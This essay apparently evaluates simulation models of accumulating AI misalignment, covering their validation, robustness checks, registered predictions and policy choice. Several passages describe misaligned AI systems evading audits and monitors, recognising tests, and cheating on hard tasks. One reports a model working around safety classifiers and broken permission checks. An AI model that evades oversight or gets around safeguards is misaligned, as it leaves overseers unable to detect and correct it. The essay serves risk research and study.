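The case for using ranges also applies to simulations of accumulating misalignment. EleutherAI's central case ends well above its 10 percent line, yet 35 percent of its sampled worlds stay below it. Using single values again hid a substantial chance of the opposite outcome. The dispute about means and medians doesn't arise here, because each sampled world either passes or fails, and the fraction that fails is the mean probability of failure.

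Precise knowledge of one input also helps little when another is very uncertain. Astronomers have narrowed the rate of star formation to within about a factor of ten and increasingly agree that most stars have planets, but N remains extremely uncertain because nobody knows how often life begins. Similarly, EleutherAI's measured misbehaviour rate of 2.5 percent does little to narrow the range of simulated outcomes while leakage and self-propagation remain unmeasured.

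Correlation between inputs also affects simulation results. In the small model with d equal to 0.6 or 0.4 and g equal to 1.5 or 2, misalignment runs away in one of four equally likely cases. If weak detection always came with strong self-propagation, perhaps because alignment is hard in general, misalignment would run away half the time. If the two never occurred together, it would never run away. EleutherAI's simulation draws its inputs almost independently, so its 65 percent failure rate could be too high or too low.

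### Where the comparison breaks down

In the Drake equation, doubling any factor doubles N. The leakage k works the same way in the small model, but self-propagation g has a threshold, so a narrow range for g can matter more than a wide range for k.

The difference comes from feedback, which a single product has no place for. The settled share in the small model is a sum of products:

k + kp + kp² + … = 0.02 + 0.012 + 0.0072 + … = 0.05,

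where p = (1 − d)g = 0.6. The first term is misalignment that leaked in during the present generation, the second is what remains of the previous generation's leak, and so on. Each term is like a short Drake equation, and the simulation adds them up. It therefore counts many routes to the same outcome, which critics say long chains of premises leave out.

Feedback also changes the effect of uncertainty. In a product of independent factors, spreading a factor evenly around its average leaves the mean result unchanged. But if g is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the settled share is 3.3 or 10 percent, which averages 6.7 percent, compared with 5 percent when g is exactly 1.5.

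Interstellar settlement poses a similar problem for the Drake equation. The equation assumes a steady state, but a civilisation that spreads to other stars makes further settlements more likely, much as existing misalignment produces more of it. Sandberg and colleagues find settlement hard to fit into the equation, but they include it when they interpret the absence of aliens. In their analysis, finding no signals from 1,000 stars raises the probability that we are alone only from 52 to 53 percent, while the absence of settlement raises it to 99.6 percent.

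Unlike the product in the Drake equation, a simulation's result depends on the order of events. Suppose the small model starts at its settled share of 5 percent. In one of the next two generations, a faulty training environment adds 10 percentage points of misalignment, and in the other, an unusually thorough repair effort raises d to 0.9. The final share is about 4 percent if the faulty environment comes first and about 14 percent if the repair does.

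Carlsmith's premises also don't show how people's responses to failures unfold over time. He expects serious failures to lead to recalls, laws or international agreements, as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But he includes these responses only as a reason to lower some of the probabilities. A simulation could let detection improve after each visible failure, although neither the small model nor EleutherAI's does this. Such a response would fail if misaligned systems behaved well long after deployment, as Carlsmith warns they might, because people would have no failures to respond to.

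The most hopeful difference is that developers can observe and change the process they are modelling, whereas astronomers cannot restart life on many planets to see how often it succeeds. Developers build new AI systems repeatedly, can trace where faults came from, and can vary their checks to see how the results change.

However, a record with no detections is ambiguous in both fields. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish failures that affect individual observations, which more observations can overcome, from a systematic failure that affects all of them. Suppose widespread and rare misalignment are equally likely, and audits are certain to detect widespread misalignment unless AI systems have learned to recognise tests, which has a 20 percent chance. After one clean audit, the probability of widespread misalignment is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent, and a hundred more clean audits of the same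 kind would not change it.

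## What predictions can be tested now

Researchers cannot check forecasts of losing control of AI against repeated outcomes, as they do with weather forecasts. The event has not happened, and if it did, there might be nobody left in a position to correct the model. A period without catastrophe is only a single result. Suppose two models seem equally credible, and one puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 65 percent while the other puts it at 10 percent. If the decade passes safely, credence in the first model should fall from 50 percent to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or 28 percent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, similarly argues that the lack of a big disaster so far is only modest evidence against rising risk. To earn trust sooner, modellers need to predict developments that would come before a loss of control.

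### What a successful prediction proves

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that even a long run of successful predictions would not prove a model true. They use "verification" to mean demonstrating that a model is true, a much stronger standard than checking that a program solves its equations. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof. Models of groundwater or climate are open because their inputs are incompletely known and even the measurements rest on assumptions. They expected the same to be true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

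They point out that a false model can make a true prediction. Someone who promises to stay home if it rains may also stay home in sunny weather, so finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining. Two wrong assumptions can also cancel out, and different models can give the same output, as Worlds A and B did.

The usual reply is that a model can still fail a test even if nobody can prove it correct. Oreskes and colleagues agree that something is wrong in a model that does not reproduce the data, and that a model becomes more probable as its successes grow in number and variety. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists and other modellers divided between those who consider validation essential, those who consider it impossible and those who think that models can only be invalidated.

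A failed prediction is often hard to interpret too, because the main idea may be sound and a minor assumption wrong. Modellers can then adjust the model until it fits. Some hydrologists calibrate a model on one half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually does poorly on the second half and the modellers tune it again, which turns that half into more calibration data.

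A successful prediction supports one explanation over its rivals only to the extent that the rivals predicted something different.

### Five predictions from EleutherAI

EleutherAI lists five observable consequences of its model and has found support for one, that newer audits find more misbehaviour in a model that has not changed. Anthropic's model cards include new scores for older models, on a scale from 1 to 10, from Petri, a toolkit for automated alignment audits. EleutherAI found that the same model's misbehaviour score tended to rise from one card to the next. It read the scores from bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, and both the version of Petri and the AI model that judged the behaviour changed between cards.

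Falling scores would have counted against the model, but almost anyone who thinks audits are improving would also have predicted a rise, as would someone who thinks the newer judges are merely stricter. Auditors could separate these explanations by giving old transcripts to the new judge and having people check every additional case it flags. Different instruments can also show changes in opposite directions. Anthropic found that its model Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of being tested more often than other recent models. According to thezvi, the Petri data showed the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong.

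EleutherAI also predicts that audits will eventually stop finding more misalignment in old models on tasks typical of their time. If auditors kept finding much more on such tasks, generation after generation, that would be evidence against the prediction. But EleutherAI sets no date, so a defender can always ask for more time. A levelling off would not be conclusive either, for the reasons given with the grid of old and new audits.

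The third prediction is that monitors miss the largest fraction of misbehaviour on frontier tasks, meaning problems that have only just come within the newest models' reach. Later audits should therefore raise the count most sharply on these tasks. The count could also rise more there simply because models misbehave more on hard problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reported that they cheat more often on difficult ones. A fair test would therefore compare the ratio of the new rate to the old rate on each kind of task. If a newer audit raises the rate from 1 to 1.5 percent on routine tasks and from 4 to 6 percent on frontier tasks, the increase is larger on frontier tasks, but the old audit found two thirds of the newer count on both. That result would count against EleutherAI's prediction. A higher ratio on frontier tasks would support it but would not show that the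 models were hiding anything, because more complex work is harder to monitor anyway.

EleutherAI also expects a sudden alignment failure to leave a hump in the observed rate, as in its simulated jump in leakage. The prediction would fail if investigators later found that actual misbehaviour had jumped while audits at the time showed no increase. A hump on its own is weak support, because the rate also rises and falls when developers discover an ordinary fault and fix it. Auditors could tell the two apart by re-testing a model from after the peak with a better audit. They should find much of the missing misbehaviour if the rate fell because the model was evading detection, but little if developers had fixed the fault.

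### Has the trend begun to bend?

The last prediction is that the observed rate will bend upwards if developers' efforts stay the same, because self-propagation matters more as humans do less of the work. A flat or falling rate well after parity would be evidence against the central case, provided audits and effort had not changed.

Anthropic's recent system cards show no clear change in the alignment trend. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour. In July, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. The Mythos 5.1 card, dated 1 September, reports a slight regression from Opus 5 but an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use.

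Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen. Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low" when it released Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", following a risk report from August. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). But the rating is a judgement that also depends on capabilities and safeguards, so it cannot substitute for an observed rate.

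These cards are a poor test of the prediction. Falling audit scores could reflect either repair or concealment. The prediction also applies only if effort stays unchanged, which it did not in a summer when both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training. Unless someone measures effort separately, a change in effort could explain any failure of the prediction.

An upward bend would not be conclusive either, because it could also come from more ambitious AI systems leaking more misalignment or from auditors looking harder. According to EleutherAI, evidence of misbehaviour passing between models, between sessions or through the software around a model would also help, because self-propagation requires such transmission and the other two explanations do not.

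This test may soon be possible. EleutherAI expected parity, at which AI would double the speed of AI development, in about a year. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Two months later, thezvi reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

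If METR and EleutherAI measure the same thing, METR's factor of 1.9 puts AI labour at 0.9 times human labour, 4.5 times the 0.2 in EleutherAI's calibration. EleutherAI used a system card from June, so its estimate was at most about five months old, and its central assumption allows only one doubling in that time. Either the starting estimate was too low for Anthropic or AI labour there has grown much faster than assumed. METR's figure doesn't refute an assumption about the whole industry, because it covers a single company and a stronger internal model than the one released. But it does show that people can test the model's assumed growth rate before they can test the outcome it predicts.

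### Beating a simple baseline

A prediction that comes true may still show no skill. Forecasters measure skill against a simple rule that needs no model, and for misbehaviour the obvious rule is that the observed rate stays flat. One common score is

skill = 1 − (model's squared error) / (baseline's squared error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one is negative.

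In World A, after developers cut the detection share to 0.3, the small model forecasts observed rates of 2.2, 2.9 and 3.6 percent for the next three generations, while the flat forecast is 1.5 percent each time. If audits then find 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 percent, the squared errors add up to 0.56 for the small model and 3.5 for the flat forecast, so the skill is 0.84. If developers had never changed the detection share, both forecasts would have been 3 percent throughout, and the small model could not have shown any skill, however accurate it was.

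EleutherAI's model has a similar problem, because its calibration assumes that today's share is in equilibrium. On the central path, the published equations give an observed rate of about 2.9 percent when AI and human labour are equal and 4 percent when AI labour is five times human labour, compared with a flat forecast of 2.5 percent. Audits would need to cover more than 10,000 tasks at each date to distinguish 2.9 from 2.5 percent reliably, even if sampling error were the only source of error. The difference is easier to detect later, but there is then less time to respond.

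The same is true of the observed rate as a warning sign within the model. A forecaster who knew only the overall figure would give every sampled world a 35 percent chance of staying below the 10 percent line. Using the observed rate at parity, which splits the worlds into groups with chances of 60 and 29 percent, reduces the squared error of that forecast by about 7 percent. Using the rate at five times human labour, which splits them into groups with chances of 79 and 22 percent, reduces the error by about 25 percent. Because these worlds are simulated, the scores show how useful the warning sign would be if the equations were right.

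According to EleutherAI, the signal survives because new evasion adds to a failure surface that grows anyway as systems become more complex, so at first it makes little difference to what monitors catch. By parity, a third of the sampled worlds have an observed rate that differs by more than one percentage point from that of every safe world. Some alarms could therefore be reliable, but a clean record is never reliable evidence of safety.

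### A simulation that OpenAI could score

OpenAI has tested a different kind of simulation against real outcomes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and keep everything up to a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The fraction of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers test after release by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

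The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use. They revised the forecasts after the release but finalized them before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table shows five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 (flat forecast) | Simulated forecast | GPT-5.4 actual |
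|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

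The simulation was more accurate than the flat forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This second comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the flat forecast was badly wrong, and nobody can identify those categories before the release.

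The headline correlation between forecast and actual rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases, is less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the flat forecast. Both are high because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes in disallowed content better than OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that previously provoked misbehaviour. Across three releases, the simulation was right for 12 of 13 changes and the standard tests were right for 7. OpenAI's blog post of the same title presents the simulation's 92 percent success rate as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes come from that release. The simulation also predicted the rates themselves more accurately than forecasts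 based on the standard tests in 6 of 9 categories. The researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test. A detector classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of traditional evaluations. People outside OpenAI can use a cruder version of this method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

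OpenAI could score these forecasts because the outcomes were available within weeks, in hundreds of thousands of replies. The simulation covers only the next reply, so it does not test whether misalignment passes from one generation to the next. The same grader also scores both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses the same deception in both, the forecast can match the observed rate while the true rate is higher. In the small model's terms, the method forecasts the observed rate y, not the misaligned share u. It can also miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

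The method could still help test accumulation models if developers replayed one fixed set of conversations with every new model and kept the grader the same. Harder tasks or stricter auditing could not then explain a change in the trend of the observed rate. Lying about tools tripled between two releases, which suggests that large jumps in a single category are fairly common, so an alarm would have to be based on more than one such jump.

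### The long test of *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known simulated collapse to be checked against data comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues. Their model, World3, linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops. In its standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century and steep decline followed, mainly because resources became ever more costly to extract.

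Economists objected at once. In a 1973 review titled "Measurement Without Data", William Nordhaus complained that Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics*, the book on which World3 built, had not drawn his model's relationships from real data and had left out technological progress. A group at the University of Sussex ran World3 with different assumptions and found that modest but continuous improvements in technology could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

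Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested the model's relationships against data one at a time, although the model combined several influences. The Meadows team answered the Sussex group that World3 was meant to show broad patterns of behaviour, not to predict dates. They also pointed out that technology which keeps improving without cost or delay is itself an assumption. Both sides made valid arguments, and data from the early 1970s were not enough to show which was right.

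Later comparisons looked favourable to the model. In 2008, Graham Turner found that three decades of data had followed the standard run more closely than the scenarios with advanced technology or deliberate stabilisation. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios and found that the best fits were one that assumed twice the original resources and ended in collapse, and one that assumed rapid technological progress and ended in a much milder decline. These two scenarios had not yet diverged enough to show which fitted better.

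Agreement of this kind supports the model's description of growth, but the collapse depends on how resource costs, pollution and technology behave under conditions that had not yet occurred. Several different futures show the same growth until then. For smaller models of groundwater, Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared forecasts with what happened later. None of the models predicted the future accurately, and several had been calibrated on records too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

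EleutherAI's model could also pass its early tests even if its long-run predictions are wrong. In the published equations, raising self-propagation by 4 percent turns the central case into full takeover but changes the observed rate at parity by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

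## Robustness checks that would make a simulation credible

Since a model's early predictions can succeed even when its long-run results are wrong, modellers often look for agreement among several models as support. If five teams write different equations and misalignment grows out of control in all five models, the result seems more credible than if only one team had found it. Philosophers of science have debated for about sixty years whether such agreement makes a result more credible.

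### Does agreement count as evidence?

The biologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for agreement between models in 1966, concluding that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Schupbach). The lies are the simplifications that every model in ecology makes. A reader of one model can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from these simplifications, so Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they still give similar results, no single simplification is responsible.

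Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to robustness analysis in 1993. They argued that if one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply is true, but all of them may be false, and their agreement may reflect a shared assumption instead of a fact about the world. They also complained that the method seems to confirm claims without any observation. *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) defended the method as a way to separate results that depend on the models' common core from results that depend on their simplifications.

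Agreement between models can be almost worthless as evidence if they share an assumption. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five models has a 70 percent chance of giving the right answer. If their errors are independent and all five support the claim, its probability rises to 98.6 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a shared assumption makes them all support the claim whether or not it is true, its probability rises only to 62 percent. With twenty models it would stay at about 50 percent, because that many models would so rarely agree independently that the shared assumption would almost certainly be the reason they did.

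In Michael Weisberg's 2006 reply, agreement among models instead supports a conditional claim: if a certain causal structure is present and nothing interferes, a certain result follows. For example, in many models of predators and prey, a poison that kills both raises the proportion of prey. This agreement supports the link between structure and result, but only observation can show that a particular lake has the structure. Similarly, the small model and EleutherAI's model both support the claim that if misalignment reproduces itself strongly enough, there is a level of repair below which it grows out of control. Neither provides evidence that real misalignment reproduces itself that strongly.

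Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) asks whether agreement among climate models shows that a prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure. None of the arguments she considered established any of these for today's models. Dethier reports an apparent consensus that agreement adds little support for claims about the future climate. Dethier attributes this to the reliance on agreement rather than to the models, and expects other uses of them to be more informative. *The epistemic value of independent lies* rejects defending robustness by treating models as statistically independent, as one might treat separate witnesses. Modellers of misalignment have even less reason to treat each agreeing model as further support for a prediction, because they have almost nothing comparable to the long temperature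 record that climate modellers can check their models against.

A new model adds support for a result if it drops an assumption that could have produced that result by itself, and the result still holds. Ten versions of EleutherAI's model with different leakage rates would all share the assumption that repair speeds up along with AI development. One version in which repair takes a fixed number of months would be a stronger test than all ten, because it drops that assumption.

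### A ledger of inputs

The easiest check is a public list that labels every input as measured, judged or fitted. It exposes guesses that readers might mistake for data, and fitted values that someone might later cite as evidence. A model fails this check if an input has no label or the wrong one, or if its author presents a result as empirical when it depends mainly on judgements. The list should also cover choices that don't look like inputs, such as the sampled ranges and the threshold for failure.

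Gan uses a fourth label, "implied", for numbers that follow from the rest of the calibration. One is the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the spread of the leader's knowledge, which is 81 percent. Without the label, a reader could easily mistake this figure for a fact about real countries.

Recording who made each judgement would also help. EleutherAI discloses that AI systems gathered most of the evidence for its parameters and that a human made the final judgements.

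### Recovering known parameters

In a recovery test, one person chooses parameter values and runs the model to produce artificial audit data, and a modeller tries to work out the values from the data alone. Like a profile likelihood, this test detects parameters that the data cannot identify, but it also catches mistakes in the fitting procedure. The test fails if the modeller's 95 percent intervals contain the true values in clearly fewer than 95 of 100 trials, or if the intervals are about as wide as the range the modeller started with.

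The values d = 0.3, k = 0.04 and g = 0.86, which produce the same audit record as World A, would make a good test. A modeller who assumed d = 0.6 would fit the data perfectly but report a long-run share of 5 percent instead of 10.

In a harder version, the tester generates the data with a different equation from the modeller's. If race pressure reduces detection along the reciprocal curve, but the modeller draws a straight line through the detection shares at r = 0 and r = 0.1, the modeller will predict that runaway growth starts at r = 0.49, when it actually starts at r = 0.80.

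EleutherAI could run such a test on its proposed grid of old and new audits. It would generate artificial grids from its sampled worlds and ask analysts to recover the uncooperative share and the rate of self-propagation. The most useful result would be how often the analysts succeeded before the uncooperative share crossed 10 percent.

### Running the model before any data

In a prior check, the modeller draws parameters from their sampled ranges and runs the model before using any data. This reveals impossible outputs, such as a misaligned share above 100 percent, and conclusions that follow from the ranges alone. A model fails if the data hardly change its result but the modeller presents that result as learned from the data.

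If d is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and g from 0 to 3, misalignment runs away in 30 percent of draws in the small model. Almost any pair of d and g could produce a rate of 3 percent in a single audit, given a suitable starting share, so finding that rate would leave the figure close to 30 percent unless the modeller already had a firm view of the starting share. If someone then reported "a 30 percent risk, based on audit data", the figure would really come from the ranges chosen for d and g.

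EleutherAI's 35 percent is close to the result of a prior check, because the only filter that removes any draws is the limit on how fast the observed fraction may be changing today. EleutherAI could show how much of the figure comes from the leakage range by reporting the safe fraction separately for draws above and below 0.03, the leakage level that makes the central path safe. It did test the convenient assumption that developers currently fix faults as fast as they document new ones. Relaxing this by 30 to 60 percent in either direction moved the headline results by only a few points.

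Modellers who see a simulation's results while choosing its parameter ranges may adjust the ranges without meaning to. Having people who have not seen any output set the ranges could prevent this. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) recommends a similar separation for estimating catastrophic AI risks, in which one group writes detailed scenarios and independent insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost.

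### Rebuilding the model from scratch

One robustness check is for an independent team to rebuild the simulation from the same question and evidence, but with its own equations. This catches programming errors and results that depend on one team's modelling choices, whereas rerunning the original code shows only that its output can be reproduced. The original result fails this check if a defensible second model ranks the policies differently, or if the two models disagree about whether misalignment stays bounded.

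Independence is harder to achieve when modellers rely on the same AI systems. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output. EleutherAI also left derivations and programming largely to Claude and ChatGPT. A second team using these systems might repeat the same mistakes.

EleutherAI asked two AI models from different companies to read misbehaviour scores from Anthropic's bar charts, and their readings agreed to within 1%. This is good evidence that the models read the bars correctly, but it isn't evidence that the scores measure misalignment.

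The small model borrows too much from EleutherAI's to count as a rebuild, but comparing them shows what a rebuild could reveal. Both have a threshold beyond which misalignment grows out of control, so that result holds under either set of equations. The size of the benefit from reducing leakage depends on the equations. Halving leakage halves the settled share in the small model, while in EleutherAI's it cuts the share from 25 percent to about 10, because fewer uncooperative systems also produce less evasion.

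### Searching for a reversal

A reversal search looks for the smallest plausible change to a simulation that would overturn its conclusion. It works best if the searcher wants the conclusion to be wrong. The conclusion fails if the evidence cannot rule out the change.

One example is the conclusion that the misaligned share in the small model stays below 10 percent. At the baseline of k = 0.02, g = 1.5 and d = 0.6, it settles at 5 percent.

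| Change from the baseline | Share reaches 10% | Share runs away |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rises | at k = 0.04 (up 100%) | never |
| Self-propagation rises | at g = 2.0 (up 33%) | at g = 2.5 (up 67%) |
| Detection share falls | at d = 0.47 (down 22%) | at d = 0.33 (down 44%) |
| All three worsen together | when each changes by 11% | when each changes by 23% |

The combined change needs only k = 0.022, g = 1.67 and d = 0.53. Varying one input at a time would have made the safety margin look twice as large. The conclusion fails because nobody has measured any of the three inputs to within 11 percent.

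Percentages are only a rough guide to which change is most plausible. If developers had measured detection (d) to within five percentage points but knew only that g was between 0 and 3, a rise in g from 1.5 to 2 would be far more plausible than a fall in d from 0.6 to 0.47. Whoever runs the search should compare each change with the uncertainty about that input.

The search also has to include the equations. Suppose misaligned systems evade checks, so that the detection share is 0.6 − cu instead of a constant 0.6. The share then settles only if

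0.02 + (0.4 + cu) × 1.5u = u

has a solution, which requires c to be at most 4/3. If each extra percentage point of misalignment lowers detection by more than 1.33 points, the share runs away, although k and g are still at their baseline values and detection starts at 60 percent. Right at this limit, the share settles at 10 percent with detection at 47 percent. No search over the original three numbers would have found this reversal at such a small share.

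Gan's conclusion that cooperation is possible at the start of a pause holds under moderate changes to the assumptions. Monitoring would have to cost 74 percent more to reverse it. The assumption that each country would end up with half of the strategic control after a race matters more. If the leader expected 60 percent, cooperation would last only until month 2.9, compared with month 18.9 in the main case. Under Gan's formulas, cooperation would be impossible from the start at about 62 percent, because the follower would gain too little from the agreement.

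Changing the definition of a decisive advance has an even larger effect. Gan treats a follower's secret advance as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the scenario, the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the advance would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

In Eicher's three-cluster simulation, tests cannot separate benign from deceptive beliefs because both score 0.7 on average. That result depends on the assumption that harm never affects which models reproduce. If users abandoned harmful models even slightly more often, benign beliefs would have an advantage over deceptive ones. Eicher suggests a similar extension, in which sufficiently harmful beliefs bring a severe penalty.

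### Registering predictions

Modellers register a prediction by publishing it with a date before anyone knows the outcome. This prevents them from selecting only the successful predictions afterwards or redefining success. A model fails if the outcome falls outside the registered range or if its defenders need an exception they didn't register.

A registration has to specify the audit, the sample, the date and the rule for judging the result. For example, developers in the small model could announce that they will raise the detection share from 0.6 to 0.8 and audit 5,000 systems one generation later. They should find misalignment in 2.8 percent of systems in World A and 4 percent in World B, so they could register that any result above 3.4 percent will count against World A. If one of the two worlds is accurate, sampling error would lead to the wrong verdict less than 2 percent of the time.

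EleutherAI would have to add dates, numerical limits and a way to measure safety effort before it could register its predictions. It reports that it chose a leakage rate of 0.9 for its comparison with *AI 2027* before seeing the results. This is good practice, but a public timestamp would let readers verify that the choice came first.

### Choosing a policy without a forecast

A model that fails as a forecast may still help people choose a policy. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts look for a policy that does tolerably across all plausible futures, rather than trying to predict the likeliest one. They test each policy under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it. They often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future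 than the best available policy for that future.

Consider Worlds A and B together with a World C, where g = 2 and k = 0.01. With a detection share of 0.6, audits find a steady 3 percent in all three. Suppose competition is about to lower detection by 0.2. Developers can do nothing, halve leakage, or invest enough in checking to offset the loss. In the long run, the misaligned shares are:

| Policy | World A | World B | World C |
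|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 5% | runs away |
| Halve leakage | 10% | 2.5% | runs away |
| Keep detection at 0.6 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Halving leakage is the best policy in World B, but it leads to disaster in World C. Keeping detection at 0.6 is never more than 2.5 percentage points worse than the best option. Developers can therefore choose it without knowing which world they are in or how likely each one is. They still have to consider the resources it requires, since the extra checking achieves nothing in World B.

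The method is less helpful when no policy is tolerable everywhere. In Gan's model, much depends on whether the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from its rival's programme. With the follower racing at full speed, the global risk of catastrophe is:

| Leader's policy | Danger from rival ends | Danger from rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
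| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |

The choice depends on the decision rule. The 0.85 percent rule has the lowest worst-case risk. The 5 percent rule has the lowest maximum regret, because it is never more than 19 points worse than the best of these options, compared with 27 points for the pause and 38 for the 0.85 percent rule. Someone confident that the first arrival ends the danger would choose the pause. Every option leaves a risk of at least 67 percent under one of the assumptions.

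Analysts can then look for a better policy by examining where the existing ones fail. The pause does badly when the rival's programme continues with weak safety research. If the rival adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, the risk in that scenario would fall from 94 to 47 percent. The remaining risk is still very high, but the reduction suggests that sharing safety research deserves attention.

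Robust decision-making also cannot protect against a force that every model in the set omits. If evasion in World A is stronger than the limit of 1.33 found in the reversal search, misalignment runs away even when developers spend enough to keep the basic detection share at 0.6. An analyst with only the three worlds in the first table would have called that level of spending safe.

### Existing guidance and sensitivity auditing

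Current guidance on quantitative AI risk modelling includes some of these checks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break them into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, select indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how much AI adds to the risk, and combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. Experts give ranges instead of single values and revise them after discussion. None of the steps is a recovery test or an independent rebuild. The method is meant to cover loss of control, but its developers have tested it mostly on cyberattacks and acknowledge that the shortage of data on actual harm makes validation difficult.

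Their approach also multiplies the frequency of a chain of events by its probability and the resulting harm. This calculation suits a cyberattack with a clear beginning and end better than misalignment that causes further misalignment.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. They also tried using language models as substitute experts. The models' estimates showed less uncertainty than the human experts' and gave a lower total risk, which is another reason to record in a ledger who made each judgement.

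Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed, covers the whole process by which a model reaches policymakers. Auditors look for unstated assumptions, mathematics that serves mainly to impress, and exaggerated or understated uncertainty. They ask whether outsiders can inspect the model and whether it answers the right question. They also expect modellers to find their sensitive assumptions before publication.

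An auditor might object that Gan's "month 18.9" is too precise, since raising the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 55 percent brings the date forward by eight months. The harder question for EleutherAI would be whether its model measures the right thing, because an uncooperative share of 10 percent could mean many small lapses or a few attempts to seize power. The difference would matter a great deal to a policymaker.

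### How the three simulations score

The table compares the published work with the six checks.

| Check | EleutherAI | Eicher | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Mostly met: sources, ranges and caveats for each parameter | Partly met: assumptions listed for each version, but values not tied to data | Met for the takeoff model: inputs labelled as targets, assumed, fitted or implied |
| Recovery test | None reported | None reported; an exact formula checks the starting population | None reported; numerical checks cover consistency |
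| Prior check | Partly met: sampled worlds published, but the effect of the data not separated | Partly met: deceptive share before selection known exactly | Partly met: alternative risk targets and a slower takeoff |
| Independent rebuild | None reported; full equations and interactive sliders available | None reported; code available | None reported; replication package and browser version available |
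| Reversal search | Partly met: single changes that bring the share below 10% | Partly met: parameter sweeps, but no pairs of interventions | Largely met: costs, stakes, similarity of rivals and end of danger varied, mostly separately |
| Registered predictions | Not met: five predictions without dates | None | None; dates presented as conditional, not as forecasts |

All three also state their limits at length, which makes them easier to criticise than many forecasts made with more confidence. EleutherAI fixes the random seed, so anyone can reproduce its figures exactly. Eicher repeats each setting about 50 times and corrects for the number of statistical comparisons.

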